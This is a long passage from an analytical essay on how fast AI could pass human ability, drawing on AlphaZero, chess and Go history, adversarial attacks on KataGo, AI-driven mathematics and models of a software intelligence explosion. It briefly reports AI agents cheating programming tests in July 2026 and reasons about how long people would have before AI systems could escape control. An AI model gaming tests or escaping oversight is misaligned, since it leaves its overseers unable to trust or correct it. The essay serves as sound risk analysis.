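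Training time for later Go programs of the same kind varied widely with equipment and method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the program KataGo, reports that ELF trained for two weeks on thousands of graphics chips, and Leela Zero for several years. KataGo overtook ELF after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips, because its author had found ways for it to learn more from each game.

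AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. If it played at an even rate, it had completed about 19 million chess games by the time it passed Stockfish. A person playing ten games a day would need over 5,000 years to play that many.

### A steep climb, then a flatter curve

In all three games, the learning curve rises steeply from random play, passes through the *human range* (the span of skill from a beginner to the best human), and then levels off. Plaat notes that AlphaGo Zero's progress was smooth, without the setbacks researchers had seen in earlier self-play experiments.

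Go players learn standard sequences of moves in the corners of the board, starting with simple ones. AlphaGo Zero found several of these in roughly the same order over its first days of training. It often played a weak corner move at first, then replaced it with better ones.

DeepMind also trained a second network to imitate human experts, which gives a rough idea of when AlphaGo Zero reached their level. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the self-taught AlphaGo Zero became better than this network at predicting the winners of professional games after about 15 hours, and became the stronger player after about 20. Sixteen hours later, a day and a half after starting from random moves, it passed AlphaGo Lee, which had already beaten one of the best human players in the world. Both comparisons are with other programs, so they show only roughly how long AlphaGo Zero spent near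 the top of the human range.

AlphaZero took four hours of training to overtake Stockfish, another chess program. Stockfish was rated hundreds of points above 2,882, the highest rating any person has reached, so AlphaZero must have passed the best human players well before the four-hour mark.

The flattening is easiest to see in AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. If random play counts as zero on the Elo scale, the program gained an average of more than 200 points a day over the first 21 days and about 17 a day over the last 19. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps and improved comparatively little over the other 400,000. In the preprint's 100 games against Stockfish after training, it won 28 and drew 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. In the longer match of 2018, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, which corresponds to a lead of about 50.

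The curve is flat partly because very strong chess players draw most of their games, which, as Silver and colleagues point out, compresses the Elo scale. A program can keep finding better moves without gaining many points if its opponent can still hold a draw. Shogi has fewer draws, and in 2018 AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, which corresponds to a lead of about 400 points. A curve can also flatten before a program reaches the limit of the game. AlphaGo Zero's larger network went well past the level of the smaller one.

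### Four hours and forty years

The first complete chess program ran in 1957 and took eight minutes to choose a move, according to Internet Chess Club (2025). Forty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Those forty years are *development time*, the calendar time a research field takes to raise its best system from one level to another. People often contrast them with AlphaZero's four hours, which are instead *training time*, the clock time of a single training run or, in this case, part of one.

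Hand-built chess programs had no comparable training time. Engineers and grandmasters spent years writing their knowledge of chess into Deep Blue, and the finished program played at full strength immediately. Training time is therefore a poor measure of how quickly machines mastered chess, since it would rank Deep Blue as faster than AlphaZero.

AlphaZero also took time to develop, but how long depends on the starting point. AlphaGo first beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015, 26 months before the AlphaZero preprint. Monte Carlo tree search dates from 2006, eleven years before the preprint. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) traces two more of AlphaGo's ideas to the 1990s: learning Go by self-play, and using a neural network to narrow down the possible moves. It describes the human design effort behind AlphaGo as "unprecedented". The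 first complete chess program came sixty years before AlphaZero.

The shortest of these figures is still thousands of times longer than four hours. Training time is more informative once a method exists and carries over to a new task. DeepMind submitted its paper on AlphaGo Zero in April 2017 and published the results for chess and shogi eight months later. In those two games, DeepMind caught up with decades of other people's work in well under a year of development, most of which was not training.

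### Chess and Go by the calendar

Chess has the longest record of ratings, which shows programs improving at a fairly steady pace. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) rates the 1957 program at about 800, a beginner's level. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* also estimates chess progress, starting with the best program of 1984 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list.

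| Year | Program | Elo rating | Average gain per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | About 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | 58 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3,558 | 47 |

Game-playing programs took about 49 years to cross the range of human skill, and they kept improving at a similar rate for at least 14 years after passing the best players. These rates are approximate because the computers also got faster and the earliest rating comes from an unsourced graph.

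The start and end dates are both open to dispute. AI Impacts ends the human range in 2006, when the highest computer rating passed the highest human one. Deep Blue's win in 1997 doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall, since a weaker player can win a short match. According to Internet Chess Club, programs did not beat beginners until 1967, when MacHack did. Chess programs therefore spent between 30 and 49 years in the human range, depending on the dates used.

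AI Impacts (2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to pass human players at Go, but most of the progress at the top came in a short burst. Plaat recalls that programs had been stuck around the level of strong amateurs for years, and that experts expected to wait at least another decade for a grandmaster-level program. Monte Carlo tree search had greatly improved programs after 2006, but not enough to beat professionals. In 2013 researchers showed that a neural network could learn Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. DeepMind combined tree search with neural networks in AlphaGo.

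The first AlphaGo was already far ahead of other programs. On DeepMind's scale, the version that beat Fan Hui was rated about 3,100, while Crazy Stone, an earlier program, was rated about 1,900. At that gap, Crazy Stone would win about one game in a thousand. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after the Fan Hui match, and Ke Jie 14 months after that. By October 2017, AlphaGo Zero was rated roughly 2,000 points above the version that played Fan Hui.

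Go programs went from beating a minor professional to beating the world's top player in 19 months. Chess programs gained little more than 50 Elo points a year over the corresponding stretch. Elo points in the two games aren't equivalent, but the difference is clear enough from the timing of the matches. Chess programs competed with masters for years before one beat the champion, whereas Go players had very little time between the first professional defeat and the last serious contest.

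AI Impacts has also measured progress outside games, on ImageNet, a test in which a program must recognise what a photograph shows. Computers took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. This range of skill is much narrower than the one measured in chess, because it leaves out the difference between someone who has practised a little and the best in the world. Chess programs would also have taken far less than 49 years to improve from a newcomer's level to that of someone with some training.

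## Whether game learning curves tell us about general AI

People who mention AlphaZero in discussions of AI risk are usually arguing by analogy, and they rarely spell out the steps. In full, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Go and chess programs went from random play to far beyond the best human players in hours or days of training.
2. They went straight through the human range because nothing about the human level stops a learning system or slows it down.
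3. AI systems will acquire the broader skills that matter for control, such as planning, programming and persuasion, in much the same way.
4. An AI system could therefore go from below human ability to far above it in days.
5. People will see no clear warning until AI is close to human ability, and they will lose control soon after it is far above.
6. So the warning interval could be days.

The incidents of 2026 already cast doubt on the idea that people will see no warning until AI is close to human ability. Most of the dispute is about speed, on which the list contains two claims. The modest one is that human level is not a natural stopping point, so AI that reaches it will probably keep improving. Chess supports this, since programs passed the world champion and went on improving at about the same rate. The stronger claim is that AI will pass through the human range in hours or days, but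 chess programs spent at least 30 years in that range, which contradicts it.

### What three writers take from the games

Yudkowsky wrote his post in October 2017, the month DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He was most impressed that AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries and still played better. He also stressed the speed, citing the three days of self-play and the two years in which programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that their makers hardly bothered to compete with professionals any more. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

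The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar comparison in *The Precipice*, excerpted in Nautilus as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). He writes that AlphaZero discovered strategic knowledge that had taken people centuries to find, in less time than a professional needs to play two games of chess, and that it far surpassed every human at Go within eight hours, a figure from the 2017 preprint. He concludes that progress "may come very suddenly", through a research breakthrough or because someone runs the first intelligent systems on thousands of times as much hardware, but he does not infer that general AI would need only hours. He wants people to start preparing early because it might take more than a couple of decades.

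In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, used the games to argue that human ability is not a ceiling for AI. MIRI's *The Problem* says that Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. That fits the matches of October 2015 and March 2016, although AlphaGo lost one game to Lee Sedol. MIRI also gives reasons that don't depend on games. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

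These reasons make it hard to believe that AI would stop at the level of the best scientists, but they don't show how long it would take to get there from the level of an ordinary person, or to go well beyond it. MIRI says only that AI is unlikely to get stuck at that level "for a long period of time", so it could still stay there for several years.

### Cheap practice and a clear score

Chess and Go suit self-play unusually well. The rules fit into a short program, so AlphaZero could simulate games exactly with very little computation, and every game had a definite result. Outside games, the effects of an action often take time to appear, and even then it may be unclear whether the action was a good one. AlphaZero played about 19 million games of chess before it passed Stockfish. If each attempt at some practical task took a day, the same number of attempts would take one system 52,000 years,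 or 10,000 copies working at once about five years.

Yudkowsky expected this objection. He answers that people had the same closed game with the same rules and still took centuries to learn to play it. Anyone who relies on the difference between Go and the wider world therefore has to believe that the world contains a lot of information that even a very fast thinker can't learn quickly, that people gathered it over centuries, and that AI can't learn it from people, although people learn it from one another all the time. Yudkowsky calls this a "world-wrecking assumption" because he thinks the world ends if it is false. He suggests writing it down and looking out for evidence against it.

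Much evidence against it has arrived since. Language models learn from human-written text, and a single training run gives them a large share of what earlier generations recorded. They still have to learn the facts that nobody has discovered or written down some other way. To learn how a new drug affects the liver, somebody has to run a trial, and thinking faster doesn't make the liver respond sooner. In such cases, how quickly a learner progresses depends on how many attempts it needs, and AlphaZero needed far more than any person.

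Some critics of Yudkowsky go further and say that Go was easy because its world is tiny. A very small neural network can predict what a move does to the board, while predicting the physical world would take an enormous one. One reply is that simple rules can still produce very hard problems, such as the ones cryptographers build ciphers on, so the size of the world is the wrong measure of difficulty. On this view, Go was quick to learn because practice games were fast to run, the simulation was exact, and the score was clear, and a field can have those advantages even when its problems are hard.

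### How many tools general intelligence needs

Hanson's doubts predate AlphaGo. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts in which the two first argued about sudden gains in AI ability, or "foom". Hanson began in November 2008 with an imaginary company, UberTool, that improves a set of tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can "take over the world". He asked what would convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance.

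The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 he saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. He led a team that did this for years, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand professionals. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up, without coming close to dominating anything. Hanson thought this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the important factor was how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. In his view, this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

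AlphaGo Zero restarted the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that one laboratory had built it with a few simple ideas and no network of specialised suppliers. Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. Nobody takes superhuman list sorting as a sign of general intelligence, for example. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool and doubted that it was close to the last one needed. He said that most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and that managing the complexity is the hard part. He had also argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a Go program's abilities are about as narrow as those of ordinary software, so a sudden gain by a small team is not obviously unusual. His main question was whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world across tasks as varied as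 those in the whole economy, and he thought a board game provided very little evidence about that.

Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but he argued that if even general AI will need many parts for each separate domain, narrow AI shouldn't look as simple as AlphaGo Zero. One reader sensibly proposed checking whether AI systems keep getting more capable over many years without getting more complicated. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo later observed that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit the same pattern as AlphaGo Zero, in which a simple, off-the-shelf design with a huge amount of computing power beat all sorts of specialised programs. Developers have continued in that direction, and one model can now write software, translate and prove theorems. Yudkowsky has clearly predicted the number of separate tools AI needs better than Hanson, who estimated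 in 2017 that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

Hanson's doubt about one system leaving everyone else behind has held up better so far. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already working on a rival proof, and in November they announced a stronger result. OpenAI's two-month lead did not leave its rivals behind. Hanson's point is less reassuring if the danger comes from all the leading systems at once, because then it matters little which company is ahead.

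### AlphaGo and the trend in Go

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training are the wrong figure for predicting how long a field takes to advance. When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo in 2021, both looked instead at progress over calendar time, and Christiano asked how far DeepMind had jumped ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987, thirty years before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie.

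Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game starts. Christiano estimated that programs gained about one stone a year between 1980 and 2015, and that DeepMind's best program ended up 7 to 10 stones above that trend. He attributed about 3 of these stones to extra computing power and at first thought DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule. Then he redid the calculation in Elo points. The program was about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012, and the earlier gain had been about 200 points a year, so DeepMind and its predecessors had made 16 years' worth of progress in five, which would put DeepMind 11 years ahead of schedule. After some allowance for hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, his best guess was about ten years.

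Christiano attributes the large jump in Go to how little anyone had invested in it before, which let a company with far more engineers and hardware make improvements that nobody had funded. Chess had attracted serious effort for decades. Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks would cause a noticeable jump in the chess ratings, and Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that they would. In the Swedish ratings, the best program improved slightly more slowly between 2006 and 2020 than in the two decades before. An average over fourteen years could hide a small jump, but not one as large as the jump in Go. Christiano expects advanced AI to look more like chess, or like aircraft and semiconductors, because so many people are already competing to build it.

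Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He said that anyone who searches the past for a measure that makes progress look smooth can probably find one, and that the climb from strong amateur to the top professionals in four years seemed enormous to him. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before anyone knew about AlphaGo.

Yudkowsky's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability of a system with all 20. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of notes on the debate, quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". The page also raises the question of how good DeepMind's second-best attempt was, which neither man settled. If DeepMind had a series of prototypes, each somewhat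 better than the last, then progress was smooth inside the company and only looked abrupt from outside. In a takeoff like that, insiders could see warning signs months before anyone else.

Christiano's theory also depends on how broadly a field is defined. Investors put huge sums into software, yet small startups still find areas that large companies have neglected. Similarly, thousands of people may work on AI while only three work on the idea that turns out to matter. Heavy investment makes a jump less likely but does not rule it out. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as about the most abrupt plausible case, and even they took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop.

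Both men measured progress in Go in years. Even on the estimate least favourable to Christiano, the field took more than a week to go from ordinary human skill to far beyond it.

### Flattening curves and the missing feedback loop

AlphaGo Zero improved far more slowly in the second half of its 40-day run than in the first, and general AI may level off too. But AlphaGo Zero levelled off far above the best human players. Levelling off lengthens the warning interval only if it happens before AI systems are able to escape control, and we can't infer from a Go learning curve where general ability would level off.

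Games show that extra skill can stop helping. Yudkowsky said he would not have been shocked to hear that even a perfect Go player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine handicap stones. People begin any contest with AI with a large advantage of this kind, because they own the power stations and the chip factories. How much that advantage helps them is a separate question from how fast AI learns.

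The game programs also lack the ability to improve their own design, which is supposed to make an intelligence explosion so fast. AlphaZero's network improved during training, but DeepMind's engineers wrote the training method, and it stayed the same throughout. Yudkowsky thinks this makes the evidence for a fast takeoff stronger, because Go programs improved very quickly even without self-improvement, which would add further speed. A sceptic can answer that the games therefore provide no evidence about self-improvement.

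I think the sceptic has the better of this, at least as far as numbers go.

AlphaZero's learning curve can't show how fast AI would improve AI, because AlphaZero was only learning to play games. Christiano conceded that AI's work on improving AI would be extremely fast if it went the way AlphaZero's training did. He sees no reason to expect that, because AI already helps a little with AI research and he expects that help to grow gradually.

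### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

Five years after AlphaGo Zero, researchers found that programs of its kind could lose to very weak players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo treats as safe until the attacker captures the whole ring. Even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, it lost 72% of the games. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help.

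Self-play didn't expose this weakness because KataGo's only opponent was a copy of itself, which had the same blind spot and so never attacked it. In theory, an idealised form of self-play would have exposed the weakness, since it leads to play that no opponent can exploit.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the fault and trained a new attacker after each repair. The table shows each attacker's success against a defender that ran 65,536 simulations per move, at least twice as many as it needs to match the best human players.

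| Defence | What changed | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack | 56% |
| Repeated attack and defence | Researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds | 42% |
| A different kind of network | Researchers replaced KataGo's usual network design with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way | 78% |

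The defences gave some protection. A defender could learn to beat any fixed attack with little compute, and new attacks became harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, from FAR.AI, the research group behind the study, describes an attacker that won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, but only 27% at 65,536. Still, most of the successful attackers used a variation of the same ring, which a human beginner can learn to avoid in minutes.

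These results weaken the argument that superhuman ability leads to loss of control, because a system can be far better than people on average and still have a fault that lets people beat it. However, the attackers had a great advantage in being able to practise against an unchanging copy for as long as they liked. AI companies can do the same with their own models before release, but nobody could do it during a takeover attempt. The failed repairs are also bad news for safety, because they show how hard it is to make a superhuman system reliable even when its fault is known. None of this affects how quickly AI passes through the human range.

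### How long AI stays near human level

MIRI's essay gives the examples of board games and protein structure prediction, in which AI spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. It generalises from these cases, claiming that once AI can do something at all, it very soon does it far better than any person. One critic replied that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in photographs.

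A defender of the essay checked the dates and largely agreed. Go programs could play reasonably well by 2009, eight years before AlphaGo Zero. Chess took about 40 years. Language models had been writing essays and code since about 2020, and in 2025 the defender still thought them comparable to people. The defender admitted that the passage was exaggerated and suggested a weaker claim, that within a handful of years after AI first competes with professionals, people usually can't compete any more.

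The defender also pointed out that steady improvement can look sudden to someone who needs a particular job done. Suppose a company wants to sort photographs with fewer than 10% errors, and a skilled person makes about 5%. The best program of 2012 was not good enough, so the company had to hire people. By 2014 or 2015 a program could do the job, and it was also faster, cheaper and could run without rest. Although the error rate fell every year, the company had no use for AI until the rate dropped below 10%, and then it no longer needed people for the job.

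If AI stayed at roughly human level for a few years, people would have much more time to respond. The critics argued that everyone would then see how important AI was, and that researchers could study human-level systems for signs of scheming and use them for safety research. One of them thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Another defender of MIRI compared this to raising a dragon in a city, where years of experience with a small dragon don't prove that anyone can manage it once it can defeat the army. This is a fair warning about what people would learn in those years, but it gives no reason to doubt that they would have the time.

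### Mathematics becomes more like a game

In 2025, the critic listed mathematics among the things AI did not yet do far better than people. It is also a good test of the analogy, because developers have made it more like Go.

Language models first learn to predict text, which has no winning score. Since about 2024, developers have also trained them heavily on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can test the code. Mathematics suits it even better when the model writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

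The check can be very fast. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers took about a day to certify a proof of 17 million lines. They confirmed that it stated the right theorem, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026), which would take a referee 34 years to read at twenty pages a day.

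Training in mathematics and programming still differs from training in Go. A Go program always has an opponent of its own strength, whereas a model learning mathematics needs a supply of problems that are hard enough to learn from but easy enough that it sometimes solves them. Programming tests are also easier to cheat than the rules of Go, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

The main steps in mathematics came in this order:

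| Date | Result | Months since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and reach a silver-medal score | 0 |
| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach a gold-medal score | 12 |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known open problem | 22 |
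| September 2026 | OpenAI solves the Navier–Stokes problem | 26 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI releases hundreds of new results at once | 27 |
| November 2026 | Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proves the Riemann hypothesis | 28 |

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. AI went from a silver medal in a school competition to this problem, the most famous in mathematics, in 28 months. The last step, from a fairly well-known problem to the most famous one, took six months. Go programs took 19 months to get from their first win over a professional to beating the world's top player. The two periods are surprisingly similar in length, and both are much shorter than the one in chess. Starting from a silver medal makes progress in mathematics look a little faster, since a silver medallist is already far better than most people.

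AI has not surpassed mathematicians as completely as Go programs surpassed Go players. It can now do a great deal of research mathematics almost alone, and most of the October results came from a single prompt. (Torres gives the number as 377, while Williams counts 706 significant results.) But Torres describes AI's most famous success, the Riemann proof, as the product of months of repeated work in which an expert mathematician guided Claude.

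This history partly supports both sides of the 2021 debate. A public series of weaker successes came before the major one, as Christiano would expect, but people were still surprised, as Yudkowsky would expect. Such a series is not much use as a warning if the people watching still expect the next step decades too late. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes and Riemann, before the end of the year.

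How far this carries over to other skills is much less certain. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the proof is the beginning of superintelligence. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that models which solve the hardest problems in mathematics still struggle to plan a wedding. No tool like Lean can check a wedding plan, or an effort to win a government's trust over several years. But some skills that bear on control do have a clear score, and the comparison with Go is most worrying for those. An attempt to break into a computer either works or fails, and a change to an AI training method either improves the model's results or doesn't.

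### The version that survives

None of these objections has refuted the modest claim that AI progress need not stop at human level. In chess, Go and now parts of mathematics, AI reached the level of skilled people and kept improving, and nobody has found a reason why other skills should be different.

The strong claim is true only of a training run, and only after people have found a method that works. A training run could still produce a jump within days. Someone who tested AlphaZero at the start of its chess training and again the next morning would have seen it go from random moves to play that no human could match. Training a large language model takes much longer, so developers who test it along the way can largely avoid this kind of surprise.

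Go and mathematics suggest that AI takes about two years to advance across a whole field from the level of a strong human to results beyond what the best people had achieved. This seems to require practice that is easy to generate in bulk, a clear score and a company willing to spend a lot of money. General ability consists of many skills, not all of which have these advantages, and AI passes people in them at different times. MIRI itself expects weaker systems to show a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills. This would tend to stretch the warning interval to years, provided that people recognise the first dangerous skill as a warning. If they recognise only the last one, most of those years will have passed.

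People did most of the research during those two years. AI systems that took over that work might find the next method much sooner.

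## How fast AI research could speed itself up

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems would take over the kind of research that people did to create AlphaZero. A company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software, meaning training methods, data, code and everything else apart from the chips, and ask how far AI progress could accelerate if the stock of chips stayed roughly the same.

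### Once round the loop

Suppose a company has trained an AI system that does AI research as well as its best people. The loop then runs like this:

1. The company runs as many copies of the system as its chips allow.
2. The copies think of ways to improve AI software, write the code and test it in experiments.
3. The company uses the changes that worked to train or upgrade a successor.
4. The successor does better research, or equally good research with less computing, so the same chips now hold a more productive workforce.
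5. That workforce goes back to step 2.

The AI research workforce could number in the millions from the start, while the leading companies now employ thousands of people. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of AI research tests, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate allows for a factor of ten either way.

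This assumes that an expert-level system needs no more computing power to run than today's models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), point out that the first such system might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. This could delay the start of the intelligence explosion, though later efficiency gains would remove the limit.

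A larger workforce would speed up research once. For progress to keep accelerating, each new model must be better than the last at producing its successor, and a model can improve at many things without improving at that. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI systems, stresses that gains in one round don't guarantee a greater ability to produce gains in the next.

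The loop can also start before AI does all the research. Davidson took this into account in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which forecast a three-year takeoff. He guessed that AI would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) to go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. In his model, this took about 12 years if people did all the research, and about five if AI gradually took over the work. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs brought the median down to three years.

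### Fizzle or explosion

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show why the loop might or might not keep accelerating. In the model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, the software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Each doubling takes more papers than the last because researchers find the easy ideas first, and whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on how many more papers each one takes.

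| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, tripling each time | Time taken | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 months | 6.8 | 0.8 months |

If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If it requires only one and a half times as many, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and an infinite series of doublings would fit into eight months. If it requires exactly twice as many, the pace stays constant.

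The *returns to research effort*, *r*, are the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the toy model, *r* is about 0.6 in the case that fizzles and 1.7 in the case that explodes.

AI software could improve quickly even if each doubling took longer than the last. Forethought supposes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With an *r* of 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would still improve about thirtyfold within a year. With an *r* of 3, they would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. In both cases, people would have months at most before they faced systems far better than the ones that started the process, which already matched human experts.

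### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. The main estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers as a stand-in for research effort and measured software progress by how much less computing it took each year to train a model to the same standard. Their central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest.

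The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. For language models the 90% range is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields start well below 1. Counting only papers on language leaves out ideas borrowed from elsewhere, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. A wider count might raise *r*, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. But computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some of the progress credited to better software may have come from this growth instead, which would make the estimates too high.

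Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, software efficiency rose about threefold, the company's computing power 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, *r* is about 0.96. Chan and colleagues take their range from the paper counts, which make an explosion look more likely.

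Estimates of *r* for other fields vary widely. Forethought reports central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way of finding the best use of limited resources) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The estimates for language models deserve the most weight because language models are the closest match to future AI researchers, but the chess estimate is below 1, so the historical record doesn't guarantee that *r* exceeds 1.

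### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues work out how quickly progress would accelerate if AI did all the research. They start from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

*dA/dt = A^(1 − β) · E^λ*

*A* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent *λ* measures how strongly extra labour speeds up discovery, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* gives the returns to research effort.

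If AI does all the research, labour (*E*) grows in proportion to software quality (*A*), and the growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A^(λ − β)*. Averaged over the three fields, the estimates are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about eight and a half doublings, the growth rate is ten times its starting value.

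If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace for training efficiency, the whole series takes about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. The 17 months start when AI has taken over all AI research, not today. The result also assumes that *r* stays at its estimated level and that no shortage of data or computing slows progress.

A *λ* of 1.40 is hard to believe because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. In practice, large groups duplicate work and get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio *r* is more reliable than *λ* and *β* individually. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between *λ* and *β* as well as their ratio. With the same *r* and a *λ* of 1, research reaches the tenfold pace after about 23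 months.

The starting speed matters even more. Forethought expects the sudden arrival of millions of AI researchers to cut the first doubling to a month or two, whereas Chan and colleagues start at the present pace. The table shows how long the pace would take to rise tenfold from each starting point if *λ* is 1.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First doubling takes 4.5 months | First doubling takes 1 month |
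|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | Never | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 37 months | 8 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 23 months | 5 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 14 months | 3 months |

Under these assumptions, the warning interval would be between a few months and three years if people treated full automation as the warning and lost control around the time research reached the tenfold pace. Both conditions are uncertain. In the 17-month calculation, the pace takes about nine and a half months to double and another seven and a half to reach tenfold. Someone who waited for a clear acceleration, such as this doubling, before acting would have used up more than half the time.

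AI would also advance further in the time human institutions take to respond. The US Senate held its hearing on rogue agents 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. At ten times today's pace, AI would make as much progress in 71 days as it now makes in almost two years.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

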